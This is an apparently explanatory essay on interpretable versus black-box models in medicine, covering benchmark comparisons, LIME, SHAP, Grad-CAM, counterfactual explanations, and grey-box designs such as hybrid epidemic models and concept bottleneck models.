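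Newer benchmarks mostly support her on tabular data, which fit in a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. Much of this work concerns tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on large collections of tables. A hospital gives such a model its past cases and the new patient's data, and the model returns a prediction without further training. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares one of them, TabPFN, with logistic regression on nine health classification tasks. Their AUROCs differed by at most 0.016 on eight of the tasks, and logistic regression was slightly ahead on two of those. On the ninth, a kidney dataset, TabPFN reached 0.818 and logistic regression only 0.688. An additive model might close some of that gap, since it can fit curves that logistic regression can't, but a hospital that chose logistic regression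 on the assumption that accuracy never suffers would have had much less accurate predictions on this task.

Foundation models do not always beat boosted trees either. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the newer TabPFN-3 scored higher than the boosted-tree program XGBoost on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885), but lower on two intensive-care datasets, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792). *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) found that foundation models were catching up with XGBoost on emergency and critical-care data, but none consistently beat it on eICU. Boosted trees therefore remain a reasonable standard for additive models, and Caruana and colleagues' models met it on both of their tasks.

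Additive models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes them as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker where the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and calls the difference a real loss in performance. The black box ranked 17 more pairs correctly in every 1,000. The additive model in that study used splines (smooth curves), which Caruana and colleagues had found less accurate than curves built from trees, so a better additive model might have narrowed the gap.

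Readable rules may even have an advantage when data are scarce. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write and revise explicit diagnostic rules, and compared them with ten other methods, including explainable boosting machines, boosted trees and neural networks. One task was to predict depression from blood measurements. With only ten training patients, the rules had an F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, of 0.623, the best of any method that did not label every patient as ill. An established algorithm for learning rule lists scored 0.411. The lead is less impressive given that half of the test patients had depression, so labelling everyone as ill would have scored 0.667. With more training data, some of the statistical and neural methods overtook the rules.

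There is still fairly little direct evidence on interpretable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (January 2026) described guidance on their comparative performance as limited, because most benchmarks focus on general-purpose methods. Existing comparisons suggest that a good interpretable model usually performs nearly as well as the best black-box model on tabular health data, with exceptions that are hard to predict. London's charge that preferring simpler models is a lethal prejudice is persuasive for a task like the kidney one, but hardly at all for a task like pneumonia.

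Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box be required to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem, so that a hospital can find out which kind of task it is dealing with. She also considers a stricter rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The reporting rule seems easier to apply, because it leaves buyers to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of interpretability.

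### Images

This view is harder to apply to medical images, because a short list of pixels would explain nothing. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy on images. She proposes changing the network so that people can follow how it reaches a prediction, and her main example is the prototype network.

During training, such a network picks out parts of the training images as prototypes for each class. To classify a new image, it measures how closely parts of that image resemble the prototypes, multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up. In one example, a network classifies a bird as a sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training set. Barnett and colleagues, whose 2021 paper Grote cites, built a case-based network for masses on mammograms. With a design like this, a radiologist could see that the network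 had counted the edge of a mass as evidence of cancer because it resembled the edge of a known tumour.

Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But her example is bird classification, which is weak evidence about detecting a faint early cancer, where the useful signs may be ones that radiologists cannot name.

These networks are also only partly readable. The prototypes and the final sum can be inspected, but an ordinary deep network still turns the image into the numbers that the prototype layer compares. A radiologist can see that the network matched two patches but may not know why it gave them a high similarity score. Concept bottleneck models, which estimate named findings before making a diagnosis, leave a similar part of the calculation opaque.

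### When a readable model is still hard to understand

Even on tabular data, a model can be too large to grasp as a whole, although each of its terms is readable. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model has 4,456 terms. They suggest looking at one patient at a time, starting with the terms that raise the predicted risk most. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top six terms were all drugs, including several used in chemotherapy, which suggests that the patient had a cancer that was responding badly to treatment.

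The six terms are informative, but they add only about 1.5 to the log odds, while getting from the average risk of 9% to 93% takes about 4.9, so roughly two-thirds of the increase comes from other terms. Caruana and colleagues say that often fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient, but Rudin says people can keep about seven things in mind at once.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, offer a test for whether a model is inherently explainable. The test divides the model into parts and requires a claim about what each part does, with evidence for the claim. It then requires the same for each way the parts combine, until the claims cover the whole model. The claims must also make sense to the intended audience and serve that audience's purpose.

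In a regression with 10,000 features, each feature's effect is easy to state and the contributions add up, but knowing this gives most people no useful picture of the model. The regression would count as interpretable only if someone could sort its features into meaningful groups and explain how the groups combine. Similarly, the readmission model is interpretable only if its thousands of terms can be grouped in a way that doctors understand. Ordinary neural networks usually fail before this step because they have no obvious parts to group. Even a tiny network with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ subsets of connections, any of which might do something meaningful.

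Merry and colleagues explain PREDICT to show that a working clinical model can pass the test. PREDICT estimates the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease using 12 predictors and three interactions, and about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use it. They write a claim for each predictor, such as that each extra year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%, then combine the predictors into four groups and the groups into the whole. They wrote this explanation for academics who work with predictive models, so a family doctor might not understand it. Because the result depends on the audience, two regulators could apply the test to the same model and disagree. The test does at least require anyone who calls a model interpretable to produce the interpretation.

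A model can pass the test and still be wrong about the world, as Merry and colleagues note of fully explainable models. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their model's curves as causal. Their pneumonia model shows small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and the second how doctors treat very old patients, but either could be an accident of the data.

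Related features make misreading more likely. The readmission model has separate terms for a patient's hospital stays over the past three, six and twelve months, so it counts a recent stay several times. If someone removed one of these terms and retrained the model on the same patients, the curves for the others would change. The asthma term in the pneumonia model was as easy to read as any other, but a doctor who did not know that hospitals sent patients with asthma to intensive care could have read it correctly and wrongly concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

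## The view that opaque models can be explained afterwards

A hospital cannot always replace a black box with a readable model. It may not find one that performs as well as an image network on chest X-rays, and if it buys a sepsis alarm, it has to use the vendor's model. Supporters of post hoc explanation would keep such models and use a second method to find out what drives their outputs.

Some of these methods are model-agnostic. They work on any model because they only feed it inputs and compare the outputs, so a hospital could use one on a vendor's model without seeing the code. Model-specific methods use a model's internals, such as a network's weights, so each works on only some types of model. Either kind can explain one output (local) or the whole model (global).

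### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply for inputs close to one patient's, much as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. To explain the 28% that the image network gave the woman with pneumonia, the software would:

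1. divide her X-ray into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, say 50 of them
2. make thousands of copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out
3. run every copy through the network and record the estimated risk
4. give each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original
5. fit a small weighted sum to the estimates, using only a few of the patches

If the estimate usually drops when the base of her left lung is grey, that patch gets a large positive weight in the sum, and the software highlights it. In symbols, LIME looks for the small model g that minimises

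Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here f is the network, x is the original X-ray, z is an altered copy and z′ is the list of patches the copy still has. D measures how far the copy is from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The same procedure works for text and tables. In one example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

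They also found a faulty model this way. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones was right on 94% of the test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were atheist. They mention a similar medical case in which patients' ID numbers happened to be strongly correlated with the outcome. Accuracy figures would not reveal that problem if the test data contained the same correlation, but a list of influential features would include the ID number.

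LIME's weighted sum of image patches cannot represent everything a network might respond to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, where no single patch is responsible. LIME could miss the overall greyness of a portable X-ray in the same way. If the model's output changes sharply even among near-identical inputs, no weighted sum will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

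The result also depends on σ and on which copies the software randomly generates. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

### SHAP

LIME is a feature attribution method, which means it gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed another, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP divides the credit using a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

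Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from two signs, low blood pressure and high blood lactate. The estimate is 10% with neither sign, 20% with high lactate alone, 15% with low blood pressure alone and 45% with both. Having both signs raises the estimate by 35 percentage points, and the question is how much of that increase each sign accounts for.

The number of points each sign contributes depends on which is added first. If lactate is first, it adds 10 points and blood pressure then adds 25. If blood pressure is first, it adds 5 points and lactate then adds 30. Shapley's rule averages the two orders, giving lactate (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points and blood pressure (5 + 25)/2 = 15, for a total of 35.

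With M features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive attribution that meets three conditions:

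- the shares and the starting value add up to the model's output
- a missing feature gets no share
- a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are

LIME with its usual settings can break the first or the last of these.

The shares can still hide how the model works. In the sepsis example, the two signs add only 15 points when each acts alone. The other 20 appear only when both are present, and Shapley's rule splits them evenly, 10 to each sign. A model with no interaction at all could produce the same explanation:

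| Signs present | Original model | Model without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| High lactate only | 20% | 30% |
| Low blood pressure only | 15% | 25% |
| Both | 45% | 45% |

For a patient with both signs, lactate gets 20 points and blood pressure 15 in either model. If the low reading came from a badly fitted cuff and a second measurement is normal, a doctor might subtract the 15 points and expect the risk to fall to 30%. That is correct for the model without interaction, but the original model's estimate falls to 20%.

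People seem to find this way of sharing credit natural. Lundberg and Lee described a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 otherwise, and asked 30 people to divide the 2 points between the symptoms. SHAP gives each symptom 1 point, and people's answers matched this much more closely than they matched the results of the other methods tested. But giving each symptom 1 point doesn't show that adding the second symptom lowered the score by 3.

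One remedy is to report the combination separately. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes SHAP interaction values, which would give lactate 10 points, blood pressure 5 and the pair 20. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) uses them in a medical example to show that the effect of systolic blood pressure depends strongly on age. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) extends the calculation to combinations of any size in tree ensembles. But a full report for a model with as many features as the boosted ensemble would be too long for a doctor to read.

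SHAP also has to leave features out, but most models cannot run with a blank in place of the lactate level, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the outputs. If it treats the features as independent, it may create patients who could not exist, such as someone with kidney failure and normal kidney test results. The explanation also depends on the comparison group. Age could account for much of the 71-year-old woman's risk if the group includes all adults, but for very little if everyone in it is about 70.

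An exact calculation for fifty features would involve about 10¹⁵ sets. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, samples some of these sets and fits a weighted sum much as LIME does, but it weights the sets so that the fit leads to Shapley's shares. Tree SHAP works only with tree models and uses their structure to calculate the shares far more quickly.

### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

For images, a feature attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, a heat map drawn over the picture. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculate how much the network's score for a class, such as "pneumonia", would change if each pixel changed slightly. Near the original image I₀, they approximate the score as

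S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel. Calculating it takes a single backward pass through the network, which developers already use in training. The method is model-specific because it needs the network's gradients.

In a gradient-based saliency map, a large value means that the model's score is sensitive to that pixel, not that the pixel contributed much to the score. Such maps may also look nearly the same whichever class they are meant to explain, as *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows with a photograph of a cat and a dog.

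Their own method works deeper in the network. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, scans a picture for local patterns, and its last scanning layer produces a stack of small grids. Each grid Aₖ records where one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score y over the Z cells of each grid, which gives the grid a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ.

It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

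map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ).

Finally, the software stretches the map over the original image. In some standard networks the grid is 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers about half a percent of the image and the map cannot outline anything small. Because negative totals become zero, an area of healthy lung that lowered the woman's estimated risk would not show on the map.

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to help fix a network that sorted photographs into doctors and nurses. The network classified 82% of test images correctly, and Grad-CAM's heat maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. In the training images, taken from an internet search, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. The maps were useful because the researchers knew that hair was irrelevant.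 A map centred on the lung would be harder to judge because of the interpretability gap that Ghassemi and coauthors describe.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, the boosted ensemble's output for the woman might have been 6% instead of 11% if her breathing rate had been 22 a minute instead of 32. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations mainly for people affected by automated decisions, who could use them to understand or challenge a decision without learning how the model works.

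To find one, the software looks for an input x′ that gives the target output y′ while staying as close as possible to the real input x. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ until the output is near enough to the target. The distance d adds up the changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies between people. This form of distance tends to produce answers that change only one or two features.

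Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that estimated diabetes risk in women of Pima heritage from eight facts about each woman. They searched for changes to those facts that would bring each woman's score to about 0.5. One woman's explanation was that her score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. Another woman's explanation involved changes to both glucose and insulin.

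This statement is about the network and does not mean that changing a woman's insulin would change her risk of diabetes. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) prefer the term "contrastive explanation" in *REASONX* to avoid confusion with counterfactuals in causal research.

Each patient also has many possible counterfactuals, and the way distance is measured affects which one the software finds. In a test on law students, one measure led to large changes in their earlier grades, while another kept the grades the same and changed their exam scores. Some counterfactuals also changed a student's race, which showed that the model depended on it. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

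Images are harder to explain with counterfactuals because the smallest change that alters a network's output is often spread across many pixels and too slight to see. Wachter and colleagues think researchers need a better way to keep the altered images realistic before anyone can rely on these explanations.

### Similar past cases

Doctors often explain a judgement by comparing a patient with earlier ones, and software can explain a network's estimate in a similar way. It runs the woman's X-ray through the network and records the outputs of a late layer as a list of numbers. It does the same for every X-ray in the training data, then shows the doctor the X-rays with the most similar lists and what happened to those patients. If three of the ten closest matches died, an estimated 28% risk of death may seem less mysterious.

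In the prototype networks that Rudin favours, comparisons with past images are part of the calculation. Here the software looks up the cases only after the network has produced its estimate. Inspecting the ten X-rays does not show the doctor what made them similar in the network's calculation. They might all show fluid in the same place, or all come from a portable machine.

### Explaining the whole model

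Some methods describe a model's behaviour across all patients. SHAP can do this by averaging the size of each feature's contribution to the output over many patients and ranking the features by that average. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes with one feature. For breathing rate, the software enters 20 breaths a minute in every patient's record, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other rates. The average can hide differences between patients, and some of the altered records may be implausible. A plot for weight, for example, might include a person two metres tall who weighs 40 kilograms.

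Another option is a global surrogate, a simple model of the kind Rudin criticises, fitted to the black box's outputs for all patients. In *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024) found six health studies that used surrogates, but only one that measured how well they matched the black box. In that study, the surrogates accounted for 68% of the variation in one black box's predictions and 57% in another's. With matches that poor, the surrogates probably misdescribe the black boxes for many patients.

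### How widely researchers use these methods

Caterson and colleagues reviewed 76 studies, published between 2017 and 2023, that applied model-agnostic methods to tables of health records. Of these, 63 (83%) used SHAP, eight used LIME and one used counterfactuals. Eleven measured feature importance in other ways, for example by shuffling a feature's values among patients and checking how much worse the predictions became. The review's table of methods has no separate entry for explanation by similar cases.

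The review left out medical images, where saliency maps are more common. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence For The Detection and Characterisation of Stage B Heart Failure* (Salih, Brady and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies of an early, symptomless stage of heart failure that used images, heart tracings and other data. SHAP was again the most common method in these studies, followed by LIME, saliency maps and Grad-CAM.

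SHAP may be popular partly because it is convenient, since it provides both local and global explanations and has a mathematical justification. Caterson and colleagues note that researchers seldom gave reasons for choosing it. Only one of the studies that used SHAP or LIME reported the settings its researchers had chosen by judgement, although these settings can change the explanation. Half of the studies that Salih and colleagues reviewed did not evaluate their explanations. Another seven only compared them with medical literature, which can show that an explanation is plausible but not that it describes the model.

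### The case for approximate explanations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate what a black box does, but argue that approximations can be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. A physics student who ignores air resistance can still predict quite well how a stone will fall.

They think post hoc explanations can give doctors a functional understanding of a model, including the ability to predict how its output will change when an input changes. In a study they cite by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, explanations made people better at such predictions. A doctor who can make them is better able to decide how much weight to give an output and to discuss it with the patient. They also cite evidence that explanations can make teams of clinicians and models more accurate, including a study by Julian Senoner and coauthors in which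 heat maps helped radiologists find lung lesions.

Like Fenech and Buston, Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgements. People who work with these experts rely on their explanations anyway, and Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold software to a higher standard. They give the same reply to the objection that post hoc explanations can be biased or encourage overconfidence, and add that developers can reduce these risks, for example by combining several explanations.

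They acknowledge in a note that the comparison with experts has a weakness. They imagine a manager who cites a lack of money when turning down new equipment, but is actually worried about how it would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money is a good reason, but the manager would still refuse if money became available. Similarly, a heat map might attribute the woman's 28% estimate to fluid in her lung when the network was responding to the portable machine. Her doctor would then expect the estimate to fall as the fluid cleared, but it might not.

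An incomplete explanation can still provide functional understanding, but only if it predicts the model's behaviour in the situations where the doctor uses it. Physicists know roughly when they can ignore air resistance, but a doctor who receives a SHAP chart usually has no comparable guide to when it will mislead, and few of the studies that Caterson and colleagues reviewed would help provide one. Researchers can test whether an explanation matches the model.

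Hatherley and colleagues also reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, the assumption that the black box problem is a single problem with one solution. They see several technical and ethical problems that need different remedies, including training clinicians, introducing new systems cautiously and reversibly, and monitoring models in use. This is a fair reply to critics who dismiss post hoc explanations because they leave some problems unsolved, but it does not show which problems these explanations solve well enough for a hospital to depend on them.

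### Explaining an output and justifying it

Even a perfect explanation of an output may give a doctor no reason to believe the output. Suppose the neural networks from the 1990s pneumonia project had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and an explanation method reported this accurately. The doctor would know why a patient with asthma had received a low risk estimate, but would have no better reason to send that patient home. Ghassemi and coauthors and other critics make this objection. Hatherley and colleagues accept it but point out that it applies to explanations in general, including those of interpretable models.

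Hatherley and colleagues answer that post hoc explanations can be part of a justification when doctors combine them with other information. They take up Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning's proposal for "institutional explanations", which cover how and why developers designed a system as they did, what they did to avoid bias, how they worked with its intended users, and why anyone should trust the company. Hatherley and colleagues would add information about the system's reliability, its training data, its strengths and weaknesses, and the unusual cases in which it tends to fail.

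Suppose that, according to its documentation, the image network performed well at five other hospitals but overestimates risk when a feeding tube is visible. If the heat map for the woman's X-ray is brightest over a feeding tube, her doctor has a good reason to discount the 28%, because the map and the documentation together suggest that a known weakness affected this estimate. With the documentation alone, the doctor would have known to be careful with every patient who has a tube, while the map alone would have shown only a bright patch.

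A reliabilist could object that the doctor's justification for accepting the estimate comes mostly from the test results. That seems right when the map shows nothing unusual, because the doctor is then relying mainly on the network's record at other hospitals. The map is most useful when it points to a problem that the documentation describes. For that to happen, the map must reflect what the network computed, and the vendor must have looked for the network's weaknesses and published them.

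## The view that partly transparent "grey box" models are the right aim

Post hoc methods leave a black box as it is and describe it from the outside. Supporters of grey boxes want part of the system to be transparent from the start and accept that the rest will stay opaque. This sounds like a compromise between Rudin and London, but people use "grey box" for at least four different things:

- a system that gives its users some of the reasons for its output, which is what the term usually means in medical ethics
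- a model that combines scientific equations with parts learned from data, the meaning in system identification, a branch of engineering that builds models of physical processes from measurements
- a black box paired with an interpretable model that imitates it
- a system that an outside auditor can inspect in part

Some authors mix these meanings. *Explainable AI* (Khan, Nayebpour and colleagues, 2022) defines a grey box as a model in which experts know the mathematics of some parts and must infer the rest from data. But one of its examples is LIME, which treats the whole model as unknown. In biology, *Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data* (Sidak, Schwarzerová and colleagues, 2022) found "gray-box" among several loose labels for models from which researchers hope to learn something.

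The auditor's sense of "grey box" resembles grey-box testing in software, where the tester knows part of a program's internal structure. Suppose the vendor of a sepsis alarm gives an auditor the list of inputs but not the formula. If one input is an order for antibiotics, the auditor knows to check whether the alarm mostly goes off after doctors have suspected an infection. The doctors who receive the alarm may know none of this, so the same model can be a grey box to the auditor and a black box to them.

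### Wadden's three colleagues

Wadden (2021), in *What Kind of Artificial Intelligence Should We Want for Use in Healthcare*, makes the ethical case for grey boxes. He focuses mainly on systems that help decide on treatment, such as one that determines which breast lesions a surgeon should remove. He thinks such a system must not jeopardise informed consent or patients' trust, and must not require more explainability than the healthcare system can tolerate.

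Wadden argues that black boxes fail on consent because a doctor who doesn't know why a system recommended a treatment cannot tell the patient why. He thinks they fail on trust because a patient may trust a doctor but not a program to which the doctor has handed part of the decision. In his view, fully explainable systems fail the remaining criterion because they lose power by using time and energy to explain their processing. He also thinks some patterns in medical images may be impossible to describe in terms people understand.

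Wadden illustrates the choice with three colleagues, only one of whom is free to help with a difficult case. Colleague B is extremely accurate but walks away without explaining herself, and many patients refuse her suggestions. Colleague W explains everything and patients like him, but he can take hours over one question. Colleague G is fairly quick and usually explains herself well, though she sometimes uses jargon that even other doctors can't follow. Wadden expects readers to choose G, who stands for the grey box.

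Wadden's example assumes that explaining takes time, which is true of people but often not of models. A doctor can add up the five-item pneumonia score in seconds. An additive model needs no extra computing to explain an estimate, because it produces the estimate by adding up the contributions listed in the explanation. On tabular data, such models also tend to be nearly as accurate as black boxes. A colleague as thorough as W and almost as quick and accurate as B would be a better choice than G. The assumption that explaining takes time is more realistic for images, where good interpretable models are harder to build.

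G's jargon is also a milder problem than a model's opacity, because she could rephrase what she said, but no rewording would help a doctor follow the opaque part of a grey box.

### Questioning a grey box

Wadden argues that human minds are semi-transparent, in reply to defenders of black boxes, who often argue that minds are opaque too. A colleague can explain how she reached a conclusion without knowing which of her past experiences led her to notice the relevant signs. He quotes a 2017 definition by James Christensen and Joseph Lyons, in which a grey box gives people enough information to trust it much as they trust one another, by combining its predictability with what they know of its goals.

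Wadden considers the objection that a doctor can question a colleague further but not a partly opaque system. He answers that designers can choose which parts to make transparent for each use, and that even a colleague's answers never give direct access to her mind.

This is true, but the main benefit of asking a colleague is that she can respond to facts she had not considered. If she thinks the woman with pneumonia is at high risk because of a shadow on the X-ray, the doctor can mention that the shadow is an old scar and ask whether that changes the colleague's assessment. A grey box can handle only the kinds of question its designers prepared it for.

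Wadden's argument therefore depends on which parts are transparent, which he doesn't specify. If the image network's output included the X-ray's quality and the area of lung analysed, the network would be semi-transparent, but the doctor still couldn't tell the woman why her estimate was 28%. The engineering designs are more specific about which parts are transparent.

### An epidemic model with one learned part

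Rebner, Mittelstät and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in bioanalytics*, describe hybrid models in which equations from science form the backbone and the learned components are confined to well-defined places, such as the formula for a rate. A simple epidemic model can show how this works. It divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R):

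dS/dt = −bSI/N

dI/dt = bSI/N − 0.2I

dR/dt = 0.2I.

The recovery rate of 0.2 a day means people stay infectious for five days on average. The transmission rate b is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone were susceptible. It changes with behaviour, weather and school terms, and no accepted equation predicts it. In a hybrid model, a neural network estimates b from data on these factors, and the equations use that estimate to calculate how the epidemic develops.

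Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, is b / 0.2. If the network estimates b at 0.3, the reproduction number is 1.5 and infections double about every seven days. With b at 0.18, the reproduction number is 0.9 and infections slowly decline. In a city of five million with 1,000 people infected, the model predicts about 20,000 current infections after 30 days with the first estimate and about 550 with the second.

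Epidemiologists can check much of this model. They can compare the recovery rate with studies of how long patients stay infectious, and b with estimates from contact tracing or earlier outbreaks. If the network put b at 3, each person would infect 15 others, and anyone familiar with the disease could see that this is absurd. The equations also rule out some errors whatever the network does, such as predicting that more people will be infected than live in the city.

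The model does not show why the network produced a particular value of b. The network may have lowered b from 0.3 to 0.18 because schools closed, or because reported cases fell when fewer people got tested during the holidays. Only the first reason would mean that the epidemic was slowing.

A learned part can also conceal a mistake in the equations. Suppose infections are growing at a rate of 0.1 a day. If the equations assume a recovery rate of 0.2, the network will fit the data by setting b at 0.3, which gives a reproduction number of 1.5. But if people actually stay infectious for ten days, the recovery rate is 0.1, the correct b is 0.2 and the reproduction number is 2. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well, but the first implies that cutting contacts by a third would stop the growth, when they would actually have to be cut by half.

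Rebner and colleagues expect built-in scientific knowledge to reduce spurious correlations and help models work in new conditions. That seems reasonable when the equations are right. Researchers might also study how b varies and replace the network with an equation, which would make the whole model transparent. In *Virtual twins and the future of human developmental biology*, Abou Chakra and Shakiba (2026) favour hybrid models in human biology but say these models rarely produce a final equation without human curation.

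### A network arranged like a drug's mechanism

In *Mechanism-based organization of neural networks to emulate systems biology and pharmacology models*, Mann, Meshkin and colleagues (2024) tested a related design at the FDA. They already had a mechanistic model of opioid overdose and treatment with naloxone, a drug that competes with opioids for receptors in the brain. The model's equations calculate how much of each drug reaches the brain, how many receptors the opioid occupies and how far breathing falls. In the last step, if the opioid occupies 60% of the receptors, breathing drops to 40% of its normal volume.

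Simulating 2,000 virtual patients in 540 dosing scenarios with the mechanistic model took more than ten days, so the researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. A black-box network fed all the inputs into one hidden layer. A semi-mechanistic network sent the opioid's data through one layer and naloxone's through another, then combined the results with the receptor data, as the mechanistic model does. Both networks estimated receptor occupancy, which then went into the equation for breathing as the final step.

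After 48 hours of training, the black-box network's error was about 13 times as high as the semi-mechanistic network's. The researchers then tested both on 2,000 new virtual patients. Their paper gives two different sets of figures for this test, but the semi-mechanistic network did better in both. For the median course of breathing, the black box's error was three times as high in one set and about four and a half times as high in the other. Both networks finished all the scenarios in 19 minutes.

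So the more transparent design was also more accurate, contrary to the trade-off that Wadden assumes. But the test measured how well the networks imitated another model, not how well they predicted what happens to patients. Mann and colleagues also say that the outputs of the network's middle layers can be thought of as drug concentrations in the brain. The training rewarded only accurate receptor occupancy, though, so these outputs may not match the real values, and a doctor who read them as concentrations could be misled.

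### Interpretable models trained on a black box's answers

In research on classification, "grey box" often means an interpretable model that a black box has helped to train. Sengupta, Grau and colleagues (2016), in *Grey-Box Model*, proposed this for cases where labelled data are scarce, and Pintelas, Livieris and Pintelas, in *A Grey-Box Ensemble Model Exploiting Black-Box Accuracy and White-Box Intrinsic Interpretability*, developed another version. Suppose a hospital knows what happened to 500 pneumonia patients and has records without outcomes for 20,000 more. It would:

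1. train a black box on the 500 patients
2. use the black box to predict outcomes for the others
3. add the predictions with the highest confidence to the training data
4. train a readable model, such as a small decision tree, on the enlarged dataset

Pintelas and colleagues hoped for a model nearly as accurate as the black box and more accurate than a readable model trained on the original data alone. *An interpretable semi-supervised classifier using two different strategies for amended self-labeling* (2020) likewise defines grey boxes as readable models distilled from trained black boxes.

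If the hospital then uses only the tree, doctors can follow every prediction. In Søgaard's terms, there is no inference opacity, but some training opacity remains because many of the outcomes in the training data are a black box's predictions. If the black box had learned that asthma protects against pneumonia, the tree could have reproduced the error, but doctors might have spotted it there. If the black box kept making the predictions and the tree only explained them, the tree would be a global surrogate, and Rudin's objections would apply.

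Vernon, Masuyama and Nojima (2024) combine the two kinds of model differently, using a highly interpretable model to classify easy cases and a black box for difficult ones. This limits how often anyone has to rely on the black box. In a hospital, however, doctors would get full explanations for the patients they were least likely to need help with.

### Concept bottleneck models

For medical images, the most developed grey-box design is the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used it to grade osteoarthritis from knee X-rays. A deep network g turns the X-ray x into scores for ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the space between the bones. A much smaller model f then calculates the grade from those scores alone:

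grade = f(g(x)).

In a simplified version with two findings, the formula might be

grade = 0.5 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs.

If the network scores both findings at 2, the grade is 2.5. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can change that score to 0, and the grade falls to 1.7. The radiologist cannot see how the network produced the original scores, but can check each one against the X-ray.

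A heat map doesn't let a clinician correct a finding, because it marks an area without naming a finding. Even when findings are named, correcting one can change the diagnosis only if the model bases its diagnosis on them. Some networks predict findings and a diagnosis in parallel, so correcting a finding leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

Koh and colleagues trained their models on data from a set of 36,369 X-rays. On a four-level scale, the typical error (root mean square error) was 0.418 for the best bottleneck models and 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The bottleneck models did worse at identifying bird species, getting between 19.9% and 24.3% of the birds wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

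Knee grading is a favourable case because radiologists assign the grade from these ten findings. No comparable list determines who will die of pneumonia. The training data also need labels for every finding and for the diagnosis, which *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, calls a substantial burden.

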